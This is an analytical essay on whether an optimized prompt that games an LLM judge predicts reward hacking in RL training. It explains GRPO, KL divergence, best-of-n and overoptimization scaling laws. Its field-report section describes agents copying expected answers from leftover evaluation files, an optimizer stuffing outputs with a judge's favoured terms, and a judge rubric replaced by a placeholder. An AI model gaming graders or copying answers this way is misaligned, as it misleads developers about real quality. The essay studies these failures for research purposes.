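# Prompt-level gaming of model judges as evidence about overoptimization in training

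## The question: from a gamed prompt to a gamed training run

Developers of language models often have a second language model grade the first one's outputs. These grades are cheap and fast, so developers also use them to improve the system, either by rewriting the model's instructions (its prompt) or by training the model, which changes its weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. In both cases, the grade can rise because the outputs got better or because they came to fit the grader's mistakes. The second kind of rise is called reward hacking. Experiments on prompts cost far less than training runs, so it would be useful to know how well reward hacking through a prompt predicts reward hacking in training.

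In an invented example, a company has a language model summarize customer complaints for its support staff, and a second model marks each summary from 1 to 10 for how well it identifies the cause of the problem. The second model gives higher marks to summaries that contain the words "root cause". An engineer adds a line to the summarizer's instructions telling it to name the cause using those words, and the average mark rises from 6.1 to 8.3. Support staff then check 100 summaries from before the edit and 100 from after it against the original complaints. In each batch, 62 summaries identify the cause correctly. If the company had planned to train the summarizer with the same marks as its reward, should it expect the same failure, a worse one, or none?

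### Judges, reward models and what they measure

The marking model in this story is a *judge*, a language model prompted or fine-tuned to grade outputs. It reads an output and writes a verdict, which may be a score, a yes or no, or a preference between two candidates. The summarizer is the *policy*, the reinforcement learning term for whatever chooses the actions, which here are pieces of text.

A *reward model* does a similar job, but developers train it on outputs labelled for preference or correctness, and it returns a number. For instance, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, gave GPT-3 models a numerical output and trained them to predict which of two texts a labeller would prefer. Anyone can read a judge's instructions, though that doesn't show how the judge applies them, whereas a reward model's standards are encoded in its weights.

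The *proxy reward* is the score that a developer optimizes, in this example the mark out of 10. The *gold reward* is an independent measure of true quality, here the support staff's count, which is used to check the proxy and kept out of the optimization. The gold reward can still be wrong. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, calls true reward an idealization that researchers approximate with separately written tests, expert review or other imperfect measures. Gao and colleagues used a large reward model as their gold standard because enough human labels would have cost too much.

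*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) models a judge's score as the sum of the gold reward, a bias that depends on features of the output, and random noise. The words "root cause" add to the bias. Errors are dangerous when they lift some outputs above others that deserve a higher score. If a judge gave every summary two extra marks, the ranking would stay the same, and choosing by score would work as well as before.

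### Three ways to optimize against a grader

*Prompt search* automates what the engineer did. A program revises the policy's instructions, runs the policy, collects the judge's scores, keeps the version that scores best and repeats the process. This leaves the policy's weights unchanged, but the revised instructions affect every later output.

*Best-of-n* also leaves the prompt unchanged. The policy writes n summaries of a complaint, and the system returns the one the judge scores highest. The system can only return summaries the policy already produces, but with a large n it can find ones the policy rarely produces.

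Reinforcement learning changes a model's weights to make high-scoring outputs more likely. One widely used method is group relative policy optimization (*GRPO*), which the Chinese developer DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). In each step, the policy writes several summaries of the same complaint, and the judge scores them. For example, four summaries might score 5, 5, 5 and 9, with only the fourth containing "root cause". The algorithm subtracts the group's average, 6, from each score and divides by the group's standard deviation, about 1.73. The three plain summaries each get −0.58, and the fourth gets +1.73. The algorithm then adjusts the weights to make each word of the fourth summary a little more likely in its context, and each word of the others a little less likely. A clipping rule limits each update, and a penalty discourages the policy from drifting away from a fixed reference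 copy. The process then repeats with new complaints and new summaries.

The value of an output thus depends entirely on how it compares with the other outputs from the same prompt, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains. The judge's quirk has no effect on a training step if none of the summaries in the group contain the phrase, or if all of them do, since it then raises every mark equally. If only some contain it, even a slight bias can steer the training. Marks of 5, 5, 5 and 5.4 give the same −0.58 and +1.73 as before, because dividing by the standard deviation removes the scale.

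The penalty in GRPO needs a measure of how far a policy has moved from its starting point, and the usual one is *KL divergence* (for Kullback and Leibler), in units called nats. For every possible output y, take the natural logarithm of its new probability divided by its old one, then average these logarithms using the new probabilities as weights:

KL(new ‖ old) = Σ new(y) × ln( new(y) / old(y) )

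Suppose for simplicity that summaries differ only in whether they contain "root cause", and that training raises the share that do from 10% to 50%. The divergence is then 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.1) + 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.9) ≈ 0.80 − 0.29, or about 0.51 nats. It would be 1.76 nats at 90% and ln 10, or 2.30 nats, at 100%. If training makes the model always produce an output that initially had a probability of one in a million, the divergence is 13.8 nats.

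KL divergence measures how far a policy has moved, but not whether its outputs got better or worse. If the 10% had been the summaries with an especially clear account of the cause, the shift to 50% would have been an improvement, and the divergence would still have been 0.51 nats. Developers nevertheless use KL divergence to limit how far a policy moves in training. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) describes a consensus recipe that keeps the policy within a fixed "divergence budget" of a reference policy, because a policy that strays too far may reach outputs on which the proxy is wrong.

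### How judges came to supply rewards

Training on a model's verdicts is called *RLAIF*, for reinforcement learning from AI feedback. The term comes from *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022), in which a team at Anthropic tried to train a harmless assistant without human labels for harm. A model wrote two responses to each of many harmful prompts, and a model then chose the better one according to a short written principle. The team mixed these choices with human judgments of helpfulness, trained a reward model on the mixture, and used that reward model for reinforcement learning. Part of the motive was what researchers now call scalable oversight, the search for methods by which a weaker supervisor can reliably judge or train a stronger system.

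In that design, the AI's verdicts reached the policy indirectly, through the reward model. Newer designs put the judge itself into the training loop. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) describes one in which a language model reasons about the policy's outputs and its judgment is the reward. The judge may score a single output, compare two, or rank a list, with or without a reference answer.

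Judges are most useful for tasks such as medical advice or essays, where no program can check the answer as a unit test checks code. For these tasks, developers write a *rubric*, a list of weighted criteria. *Grad2Reward* (2026) describes the procedure common to several methods from 2025. The judge marks a criterion true or false for an output, the output earns that criterion's weight if the mark is true, and the reward goes to an algorithm such as GRPO. When there are several criteria, the reward is a weighted sum of their scores, according to *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026). *Judging the Judges* (Liu, Harrington and colleagues, 2026) applies rubric rewards to medicine and science, with five different models as judges.

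Large developers do this too. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that, for tasks that are hard to verify, DeepSeek replaced reward models that output a single number with rubrics and a judge. The judge is the policy network itself, which reinforcement learning trains to write and to grade at the same time. So the question about the complaint summaries also applies to systems in wide use, though their grader may change during the run.

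### Reward hacking and overoptimization

*Reward hacking* means gaining proxy reward by exploiting the grader's errors, whether or not true quality falls. *Overoptimization* is the stage at which proxy reward still rises while true quality falls. The "root cause" prompt is reward hacking without overoptimization, because 62 in 100 summaries were correct both before and after. Suppose the company went further and the summarizer began to invent root causes for complaints that gave none. If the mark then rose to 9 while correct summaries fell to 50 in 100, the company would have both reward hacking and overoptimization.

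Aouad and colleagues treat the two terms as interchangeable. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, use "reward hacking" in a narrower and a wider sense. Their formal definition requires that the true objective suffer, which would exclude the "root cause" prompt. Elsewhere they include policies that merely bypass the objective, and they describe amplifying superficial traits that earn high scores as the most common form of hacking. This wider sense would include the prompt. Wahi explicitly uses the wider sense, writing that a fall in quality is one sign of hacking, but that an exploit can also be present from the beginning, or raise the score without changing quality.

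The wider usage seems better suited to prompts, where the only harm may be that a developer believes in an improvement that never happened. It also guards against inferring too much from a prompt that raises the score without improving the work. Such a prompt shows an error in the judge, but not that more optimization would make the work worse.

### Four questions about the inference

The inference from "this prompt gamed the judge" to "training against the judge will go wrong" involves several claims. The easiest to support is that the judge has a flaw. A gamed prompt is nearly direct evidence of this, since the judge gave high marks to outputs that did not deserve them, though it takes a gold measure to establish that they did not. The evidence also concerns only one judge in one set-up. A training run may use a different rubric, add a reference answer or average several judges. If the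 judge learns along with the policy, the flaw may also disappear partway through the run or grow.

Assuming the flaw exists, **will training find it too?** It might, because exploiting the flaw earns the same reward in training. But an instruction can make the policy do something it would almost never do unprompted, whereas GRPO can reinforce a behaviour only once it appears in a sample. *DeepSeekMath* sampled 64 outputs per question. If one summary in a hundred contains the phrase, a group of 64 has about a 47% chance of including at least one such summary. At one in ten thousand, the chance is about 0.6%. Training might therefore miss the flaw that the prompt exposed and settle on another that turns up more often in the policy's samples, perhaps one that nobody would have thought to put into an instruction.

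Another question is **whether training will exploit the flaw more severely than the prompt did**. It might, because training can adjust behaviour in far more ways than a paragraph of instructions can, and it keeps rewarding the exploit for as long as the exploit raises the score. But a KL penalty or early stopping may halt the drift, and honest improvements also earn reward, so they compete with the exploit. "More severely" could mean that the exploit becomes more frequent, that the gap between proxy and gold reward widens, or that the gold reward itself falls, and none of these guarantees the others.

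The last question is **whether a prompt search that finds nothing shows that training is safe**. This question matters most to a developer who wants to use prompt search as a quick safety test. Although one successful exploit proves that a flaw exists, failed attempts don't rule one out. How strongly they suggest safety depends on how thorough the search was and whether it could have produced the outputs that training would produce. Wahi distinguishes the policies that a method can represent from those that a particular optimizer can reliably find, and either limit could explain why a prompt search found nothing.

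### Is prompt search really the weaker optimizer?

Much of the inference's appeal comes from assuming that prompt search is weak and reinforcement learning is strong, so that reinforcement learning will exploit whatever prompt search can, and do so more severely. That assumption needs testing. An optimizer can be weak because it can reach few policies, stays close to the starting point, or is slow to find the policies it can reach, and a method that is weak in one of these ways may be strong in another. Wahi grants that the usual intuition, that more expressive optimization permits worse hacking, captures something important, but he denies that the differences between prompts, selection and training form an "unconditional safety ladder".

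The complaint summaries show why. Suppose the engineer's one-line edit raised the share of summaries containing "root cause" from 10% to 95%. That is a KL divergence of about 1.99 nats, even counting only whether each summary contains the phrase. Best-of-n, whose divergence is at most ln n − (n − 1)/n, would need at least 19 samples per complaint to move that far, and a GRPO run would get there through a series of restrained updates. Measured by KL divergence, the edit is a strong optimizer. But Gao and colleagues caution that KL divergence is a poor basis for ranking different methods, because a policy can diverge a great deal through changes unrelated to the reward, while a small, well-aimed change can transform its behaviour.

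## Prompt search against a judge in a working system

The complaint summarizer was a hypothetical example, but an optimizer in a production system has made much the same edit. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) is a field report on several months of automatic prompt search on agents that review contracts, check clauses against company policy and rate code. Wahi was trying to improve the agents, and catalogued eleven ways the scores were misleading. The evidence comes from ten test suites of 9 to 100 cases, all run on one family of proprietary models.

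### How the loop works

In the policy suites, each case is a contract clause. A human reviewer has recorded whether the clause breaks the policy, which words are at fault, and why. The agent must supply the same three things. Simple programs check its yes-or-no answer and quoted words against the reviewer's, and a judge decides whether its explanation means the same as the reviewer's.

One round of the search then goes as follows:

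1. A coordinating agent runs the current prompt on the training cases and collects the grades.
2. A model called the Critic reads the failed cases and diagnoses what went wrong. It may not write any prompt text.
3. The Optimizer, another model, turns the diagnosis into a small edit, normally no more than two changed instructions and one new example.
4. Mechanical checks reject edits that exceed those limits, break the output format, or tell the agent to read files or run commands.
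5. The Teacher, also a model, reads the edit and accepts or rejects it, partly on whether the new rule would hold for unseen cases.
6. The coordinator applies an accepted edit, reruns the training cases, and keeps the edit if the pass rate is at least as high as before.

The search ends after three rounds without improvement. Wahi added some of these checks in response to the failures described below, so not every faulty edit had to pass all of them.

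Wahi's main safeguard is that a mechanical rejection always overrides the Teacher's approval. This does little against an edit that games the judge, because the pass rate in step 6 includes the judge's verdicts. Larger suites hold back some cases to detect overfitting, but the same judge grades those too. In the largest suite, one optimization pass raised the pass rate by 11.1 points on 81 training cases and by 10.5 points on 19 held-out ones. This is decent evidence that the new prompt raises the pass rate on unseen contracts, but it can't show whether the contracts got better or the judge was only more likely to pass them.

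### An edit that copied the judge's vocabulary

The judge that graded explanations gave heavy weight to certain standard terms. The Optimizer proposed an edit that made the agent begin every explanation with a fixed preamble full of these terms. The pass rate for explanations rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, while the agent's precision in identifying defects did not change. The earlier edits had not pointed the Optimizer towards these terms. This is reward hacking without overoptimization, by the definitions given earlier.

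Wahi gives no figures for precision and doesn't name the suite or its size. If the suite has 100 cases or fewer, the two pass rates can be based on the same number of cases only if that number is 65, and none of the ten suites has 65 cases. A change from 3 of 13 to 8 of 10 would fit the reported rates, but it would mean the judge graded a different set of explanations after the edit. A 57-point rise is hard to explain by that difference alone, though the rates may be based on very few explanations.

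Precision is also an imperfect gold reward, because it measures whether the agent finds defects, while the judge graded how the agent explained them. Explanations can improve without any change in detection. Wahi also reports that a judge of this kind wrongly failed an explanation for lacking a standard phrase, even though the explanation agreed with the human reviewer about the clause. If such errors were common, the original 23.1% was too low, and some of the gain came from sound explanations getting credit. Human grades for the explanations before and after the edit would settle this. Without them, the safe conclusion is that wording alone could change this judge's score substantially.

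### Failures that lay outside the judge

The most dramatic scores in the paper came from copied answers, not from a judge's errors. In early runs the agents had file tools, and their workspace still contained results from previous evaluations, so they opened these files and copied the expected answers. On a suite of 47 contract cases they scored 100%, against 68.1% once Wahi had removed the tools and the files. The same happened on five other suites, where scores without copying ranged from 35.3% to 88.9%. A badly written test case revealed the copying. Its reference answer treated a full stop in a standard preamble as a fatal violation, which no honest analysis would do, so a perfect score meant the agent must have seen the answers. Wahi now recommends planting such cases on purpose.

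Wahi classes both the copying and the vocabulary edit as reward hacking, but they support different predictions about training. The copied answers matched the reference, so even a flawless judge would have passed them. Whether a training run was open to the same exploit would depend on whether its environment contained the same files, not on the quality of the judge.

Another case is closer to overoptimization. A bug in the software that imported human feedback marked some violating clauses as compliant. When the agent correctly reported that an agreement lacked mandatory tax clauses, the judge relied on the faulty label and marked this as a mistake. The Optimizer then deleted the tax rules from the prompt. The score improved while the agent got worse at its job, but the error came from the label, not the judge.

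### Tuning the judge itself

Wahi also ran a simpler search on the judge's prompt, to bring its ratings of code closer to those of experts. In an early version, the optimizer replaced the whole scoring rubric with a placeholder. The scoring program could then no longer read the judge's replies, so it filled in a default rating of 3 out of 5 each time. Because the experts' ratings clustered closer to 3 than the judge's had, the average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92, and the search accepted the placeholder.

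A later prompt matched the reference ratings exactly in 80% of cases on the 15 code directories used for tuning, but in only 51.9% on the full suite of 54. Wahi attributes the drop to overfitting to the tuning cases. That is probably part of the cause, but the source of the labels also changed. Senior engineers had rated only the 15 tuning directories. For the other 39, Wahi used ratings from a model tuned to come within 0.3 points of the engineers' ratings on average. If the judge still matched 12 of the 15 in the full run, it matched 16 of the other 39, or 41%. Some of the mismatches among those 39 may be the labelling model's errors, and there isn't enough data to separate the two causes.

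Rewriting the rubric didn't help much either. Over four rounds of revisions, agreement stayed between 42.6% and 46.3%, no better than with the original prompt. It reached 51.9% only when Wahi made the judge write its reasons before its score. That is 28 directories judged correctly instead of the original 25, and both counts come from single runs, so even this gain is uncertain. A developer who finds a flaw in a judge shouldn't start training on the assumption that a clearer rubric has removed it.

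### What a model's "hacking" flag is worth

People can spot a preamble stuffed with jargon by reading the prompt, but this is slow. *PrefPO* (Singhal, Tambwekar and Maamari, 2026) instead used another model, GPT-4.1, to check prompts from two optimizers. TextGrad revises a prompt using a model's written critiques. In PrefPO, the paper's own method, a model compares the outputs of two prompts and another call rewrites the losing prompt. The paper tested both on 148 writing tasks with requirements that a program can check, such as a word limit. GPT-4.1 flagged 85.8% of TextGrad's optimized prompts for "prompt hacking", against 37.2% of PrefPO's.

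Prompt hacking here means adding restrictions beyond the stated criteria to make a pass more likely. A prompt might ask for 200 words when the limit is 300, or for exactly 65 sentences when the task requires at least 50. A program checks the result, and a 200-word text does meet a 300-word limit, so this differs from fooling a judge. Singhal and colleagues argue that the extra restrictions make the writing worse in ways the score doesn't reflect. That is plausible, but flagging a prompt for prompt hacking doesn't measure the quality of the writing.

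GPT-4.1 also raised false alarms. It flagged 12.8% of the original prompts, which no optimizer had touched, including one that only asked for an answer in English. Singhal and colleagues therefore advise trusting the difference between the methods more than the absolute rates. But the methods also produced prompts of different lengths. TextGrad's were on average 14.7 times as long as the originals and PrefPO's 4.7 times, and GPT-4.1 had instructions to check every line. If each stretch of text as long as an original prompt had an independent 12.8% chance of triggering a flag, the expected rates would be 1 − 0.872^14.7, or about 87%, for TextGrad and 1 − 0.872^4.7, or about 47%, for PrefPO. This calculation is crude, not least because added restrictions are one reason the prompts got longer, but it shows that false alarms could produce a gap of roughly this size.

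GPT-4.1 voted three times on each prompt, and the votes were usually unanimous. That shows only that its judgments were consistent, and no human checked the flags. Where people have checked such flags, the results depend on the task. In *EvilGenie* (2025), a benchmark for cheating on programming problems, GPT-5 raised one false alarm on unambiguous problems and missed no known case. *BAITBENCH* (2026) put optional shortcuts into machine learning tasks and had two models look for agents that took them. The two models agreed on 93.6% of runs. On 25 cases chosen mainly for their difficulty, each matched the human verdict on only 19, and both were wrong in 5 of the 23 cases where they agreed. Deciding whether a restriction in a prompt is "unnecessary" seems closer to these hard cases than to spotting plain cheating on a test. The flags are therefore useful for choosing which prompts to read,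 but they are a poor measure of how much gaming took place.

### Earlier evidence from feedback loops

In 2024, researchers had already seen scores drift away from quality without any training, and called it *in-context reward hacking*. In *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, Pan, He and colleagues (2024) had a model revise each of 23 college application essays five times. A second copy of the model scored every draft and suggested improvements. Three human annotators per essay graded the drafts with the same rubric. With GPT-3.5 in both roles, the judge's scores rose well above the human ones, and in the last revision human scores fell while the judge's held steady. With GPT-4, the judge still scored the essays too high, but human scores were rising by the end.

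The experiment also included a control that Wahi's observations lack. When the same GPT-3.5 judge saw one essay at a time without the earlier conversation, it gave scores close to the human scores. The gap also shrank, and was no longer statistically significant, when the writer and the judge saw different numbers of past drafts. So the inflated scores came largely from the history that the two copies shared. A judge that sees each answer on its own during training would not have this history, so the flaw might not appear there.

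The other 2024 paper is *Feedback Loops with Language Models Drive In-Context Reward Hacking*, by Alexander Pan, Jones, Jagadeesan and Steinhardt. In their summary, a model repeatedly rewrote tweets to make them more engaging, and the tweets became more toxic. Toxicity was a side effect that the score didn't measure, whereas the essay judge misjudged the quality it was supposed to rate.

Wahi notes in the later paper on optimization methods that both experiments revised individual texts, so a faulty revision might spoil only one answer, unlike an edit to a shared prompt. More recently, *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents*, reprinted in an appendix to *SpecBench* (2026), found the same pattern in thousands of runs in which agents repeatedly revised programs. The score improved without any real gain in 73.8% of optimizations on one benchmark and 46.8% on another. That score came from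 running the code, though, so the figures don't apply to language models as judges.

### From a gamed prompt to a prediction

Prompt search against a judge doesn't always produce gaming. Elganayni, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Exploiting LLM-as-a-Judge Disposition on Free Text Legal QA via Prompt Optimization*, optimized prompts for answering Swiss law exams against either a lenient or a strict judge, then tested them on 2,541 new questions. Scores from the judge used in the search rose by 2.8 to 6.7 points out of 100. Every prompt also raised the other judge's scores, by 3.5 to 12.1 points after a search with the lenient judge and by 1.0 to 5.8 after a search with the strict one. Gains that appear under both judges are unlikely to come from one judge's quirks, although two language models can share a bias. The strict judge's feedback also produced prompts with invented legal terminology,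 which closely resembles the vocabulary edit.

*DUET* (Gao, Pal and colleagues, 2026) also revised the grader's instructions, alternating between the grader and the agent it graded. Both improved on all four benchmarks. By default, a separate set of labelled examples determined which version to keep, so a gamed prompt had to pass a check that the grader didn't control. A variant without that check did about as well.

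Wahi's vocabulary edit therefore doesn't show how often prompt search goes wrong. Wahi warns against inferring frequencies from the catalogue, which records only failures found during other work. The edit does show that this judge had a flaw and that a search using small, readable edits could reach it. It is much weaker evidence about training. Wahi describes the production evidence as "not a controlled estimate of the full trajectory", and the vocabulary edit has only two data points, one before and one after. Precision might have stayed level or collapsed under further optimization. It is also unknown how often the agent used the judge's favoured terms before the edit instructed it to, and reinforcement learning would have depended on that earlier use to find the flaw. Tracing the full curve would require holding the policy and the grader fixed, increasing the optimization in steps, and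 measuring true quality independently at each one.

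## Best-of-n and reinforcement learning against the same reward model

Gao and colleagues traced curves of this kind in 2022, in the first careful measurement of a weaker optimizer, best-of-n, and a stronger one, reinforcement learning, against the same proxy. They used reward models rather than judges as graders and did not search over prompts, so their results apply to prompt-level gaming only by analogy. But the results show how much of the damage measured under one method carries over to another.

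### A reward model in place of people

The gold scores came from a reward model with 6 billion parameters, which OpenAI had built for InstructGPT, an early instruction-following model. A policy with 1.2 billion parameters wrote 100,000 pairs of answers, with both answers in a pair responding to the same prompt, and the answer with the higher gold score was always labeled the better one. Gao and colleagues held back 10,000 of these comparisons for validation and used the rest to train proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimized the policy against each proxy with either best-of-n or proximal policy optimization (PPO), the algorithm from which GRPO descends. They scored the results with the gold model, which played no part in this optimization.

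The riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" shows how individual answers changed as n grew. With a 12-million-parameter proxy, the best of 10 answers was "A sponge", with a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. The best of 100 was about a tornado, with a proxy score of 0.90 and a gold score of −0.34. The best of 30,000 was about a pothole, and its gold score was 0.55, higher than the correct answer's. So the gold model makes mistakes too, and the experiment can't detect harm that the gold score doesn't reflect. Results for single questions are also erratic, so the curves below show averages over many prompts.

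### How far best-of-n moves a policy

The KL divergence of best-of-n doesn't have to be estimated from samples, because it follows from n. Rank each output by u, the share of the policy's outputs that the proxy scores lower. For one random output, u is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. For the best of n, it has density n × u^(n−1), which is also the ratio of the new probability to the old one. The average logarithm of this ratio is ln n plus (n − 1) times the average of ln u, and that last average is −1/n. Therefore

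KL(best-of-n) = ln n − (n − 1)/n

For n = 16 this is 2.77 − 0.94, or about 1.84 nats. For n = 1,000 it is 6.91 − 1.00, or about 5.91 nats.

The derivation assumes that the policy almost never produces the same output twice. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proves that in general the formula gives only an upper bound. If a policy produces only two outputs, with equal probability, the divergence cannot exceed ln 2, or 0.69 nats, however large n is. The paper also proves that the error is at most 2n(n − 1) times the probability of the most likely output. If no answer has a probability above one in a billion, the formula is off by at most 0.002 nats at n = 1,000. The formula is therefore usually safe to use for long answers.

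### The two curves and their peaks

Let d be the square root of the KL divergence, and let R be the gain in gold reward over the unoptimized policy. Gao and colleagues found that these curves fitted their results:

Best-of-n: R(d) = d(a − b × d)

Reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(a − b × ln d)

The constants a and b differ between the methods and depend on the proxy. Roughly, a sets how fast gold reward rises at first, and b sets how fast the proxy's errors reduce the gain.

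Each curve peaks where its slope is zero. For best-of-n, the slope is a − 2bd, so the peak is at d = a/(2b). For reinforcement learning, the slope is a − b ln d − b, which is zero when ln d = a/b − 1. At that point the bracketed term in the curve, a − b ln d, equals b, so the peak gain is bd.

| | Best-of-n | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Peak at d = | a/2b | e^(a/b − 1) |
| Gain at the peak | a²/4b | b × e^(a/b − 1) |
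| Whole gain lost at d = | a/b | e^(a/b) |

The reinforcement learning curve can't be right close to the starting point, where its slope is infinite. Gao and colleagues chose the form of the best-of-n curve from data up to n = 1,000, then ran best-of-n with up to 60,000 samples, about 10 nats. The curve predicted the result well, which is a harder test than most fitted curves pass.

The last row of the table shows why the two methods carry different risks. Best-of-n loses its whole gain at twice the peak's d, or four times its KL divergence. With the invented values a = 1 and b = 0.2, the peak is at 6.25 nats, which takes about 1,400 samples per prompt. Losing the gain takes 25 nats, or about 200 billion samples per prompt, which nobody will run. In reinforcement learning without a KL penalty, KL divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps, so d grew roughly in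 proportion to the steps. If both patterns held beyond the peak, the gain would be gone after e, or 2.7, times as many steps as it took to reach the peak. This is an extrapolation, but a developer could easily overshoot by that much. Best-of-n is partly protected by the number of samples it would need, so avoiding the loss with best-of-n is not evidence that the proxy is good.

### Different distances, similar damage

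Reinforcement learning needed far more KL divergence than best-of-n to achieve the same gain, and it overoptimized at a larger divergence. Gao and colleagues explain that best-of-n searches close to the original policy, while each training step starts from where the previous one ended. The same divergence, such as 6 nats, therefore reflects a different amount of optimization in each method, so a developer can't use the divergence at which best-of-n peaked to decide when to stop training.

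The methods looked much more alike when Gao and colleagues plotted gold reward against proxy reward. At first, reinforcement learning needed a somewhat larger rise in the proxy to match the gold reward of best-of-n, but it later reached a higher peak. The lag in gold reward after best-of-n raises the proxy by one unit is therefore a rough guide to the lag after training raises the same proxy by one unit, and best-of-n takes less compute.

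Random error in the proxy can't explain why gold reward eventually falls. Suppose the proxy is the gold reward plus independent noise, both normally distributed. The expected gold gain is then the proxy gain multiplied by

Var(gold) / (Var(gold) + Var(noise))

When gold reward and the proxy's error have equal variances, half of every proxy gain is a gain in gold reward. The developer gets less improvement than the proxy indicates, but gold reward never declines. It can decline only if the proxy's errors get worse as the policy moves away from the outputs the proxy was trained on. Gao and colleagues give the example of a proxy that learns to score long answers highly because longer answers were better in its training data, and continues to do so at lengths where longer answers are no longer better.

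A KL penalty let the policy reach a higher proxy score at a given divergence but didn't change the gold reward at that divergence, so it acted like early stopping. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may be sensitive to the training settings.

### Larger graders and larger policies

Larger proxies gave better results under both methods. The constant b fell smoothly as proxies grew, roughly in line with the logarithm of their size, while a single value of a fit all the reinforcement learning runs. Small reductions in b matter because b appears in an exponent in the formula for the peak. With a = 1, lowering b from 0.5 to 0.4 would move the peak from d = 2.7 to d = 4.5 and raise the peak gain from 1.36 to 1.79.

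More comparisons also helped, but only beyond about 2,000. Below that, proxies of every size did little better than chance, and repeating the same comparisons helped much less than adding new ones. Validation loss was 0.686 after one pass over 2,000 comparisons, where guessing gives 0.693. It was 0.684 after four passes over the same comparisons and 0.655 after one pass over 8,000 different ones.

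The 6-billion-parameter policy started from a higher gold reward than the 1.2-billion-parameter policy and gained less from optimization. But gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence for both, and the gap between proxy and gold reward was almost the same. On this evidence, a more capable policy doesn't exploit a given reward model more than a less capable one does.

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) wrote nine flawed reward functions for four simulated tasks: controlling traffic, setting epidemic restrictions, dosing insulin and playing an Atari game. They trained networks of different sizes, the largest being 100 to 10,000 times the size of the smallest, depending on the task. As the networks grew, true reward fell in five of the nine cases, and in four of those it fell suddenly once the network passed a certain size.

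In one traffic task, the network controlled a car joining a motorway. The true goal was a short average commute, but the reward was the average speed of all cars. Smaller networks merged, which slowed the other traffic slightly. Larger ones stopped the car on the ramp, which kept the motorway traffic moving fast and raised the average speed. But the stopped car never arrived, so the average commute became much longer. Tests on small networks would have given little warning of this, and Pan and colleagues conclude that extrapolating trends isn't enough to ensure safety.

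The two results are compatible. Gao and colleagues compared only two policies, one five times the size of the other, and could easily have missed a threshold. The kind of flaw may also matter. A network has to be capable enough to discover the strategy of stopping on the ramp, whereas both text policies could probably already write the sort of answer that a weak proxy overrates. Gao and colleagues also expected that their curves might not hold for models able to manipulate the proxy deliberately, which their models could not do.

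Later work found overoptimization in *direct alignment* too. These methods, of which direct preference optimization (DPO) is the best known, train a policy directly on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, with no separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) tested three such methods on summarizing Reddit posts, with GPT-4's preferences as the gold measure. As the KL budget grew, the win rate rose and then fell, and runs with loose budgets often did best after only a quarter of the training data. In these tests, the smallest model, with 1 billion parameters, overoptimized more than the largest, with 6.9 billion. But a DPO policy also serves as its own implicit reward model, so a larger policy comes with a larger reward model, which may explain the difference.

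Rafailov and colleagues also found that the reinforcement learning curve above fitted their win rates well, but a quadratic in d, the form of the best-of-n curve, fitted about equally well. Results like these can establish that the curve has a hump without settling which formula describes it.

Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, also varied policy size separately from judge size. They trained story-writing policies with an online form of DPO, in which a judge compares fresh pairs of outputs throughout training, and used a 32-billion-parameter model trained on Reddit votes as the gold measure. With a 4-billion-parameter judge that reasons before its verdict, the gold rating peaked around step 130 for an 8-billion-parameter policy and around step 320 for a 4-billion-parameter one. Two smaller policies peaked near the end of the roughly 460 steps.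 With a judge that gave only a verdict, larger policies reached higher gold ratings and showed no such early decline. These peaks are given in training steps rather than KL divergence, and the results aren't averaged over repeated runs. Still, the larger policy in the 2022 experiment covered less KL divergence per step, so the change of units doesn't obviously explain the difference between the two results. The earlier finding that policy size has little effect on overoptimization now seems specific to one set-up.

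### How much optimization the training data can support

Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for how results depend on the amount of training data, but Aouad and colleagues proposed one in September 2026. Their theory treats optimization as picking the best item from a set of items whose true values follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. When m is large, the best of m items is on average about σ√(2 ln m) above the mean.

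Two things limit how many items the optimizer can usefully choose among. A KL budget of K nats allows a choice among roughly e^K outputs. And M comparisons can involve at most 2M outputs, of which only some fraction p is relevant to a given prompt. The smaller limit applies:

gain ≤ σ√(2 × min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)})

Aouad and colleagues also constructed cases that come within a constant factor of this bound, so it can't be improved by much. The bound implies that the KL budget should grow with the logarithm of the amount of data. A smaller budget leaves some of the information in the comparisons unused, while a larger one brings no further gains and risks overoptimization. The bound also implies that adding data has steeply diminishing returns. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises ln M from 6.4 to 12.6, and its square root by only 40%.

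They tested this with a gold reward model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion, each trained on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. They sampled 8,192 responses from a fixed policy for each of 128 new prompts, ran best-of-n with n up to 8,192 (about 8 nats), and recorded the highest average gold gain each proxy reached. For the smallest proxy, a curve in √(ln M) explained 99.2% of the variation in this peak, compared with 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M. For the largest proxy, the √(ln M) curve explained 97.2%.

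A curve in plain ln M did nearly as well, at 99.0% for the smallest proxy, and slightly better when the preference labels for that proxy were noisy. Each fit used only ten trained proxies, and the two functions are hard to tell apart over this range. Returns to data clearly diminish steeply, but the exact formula is less certain. Because the fits use only the peak for each proxy, they test the law's dependence on data much more directly than its dependence on KL. They also don't describe how fast gold reward falls after the peak.

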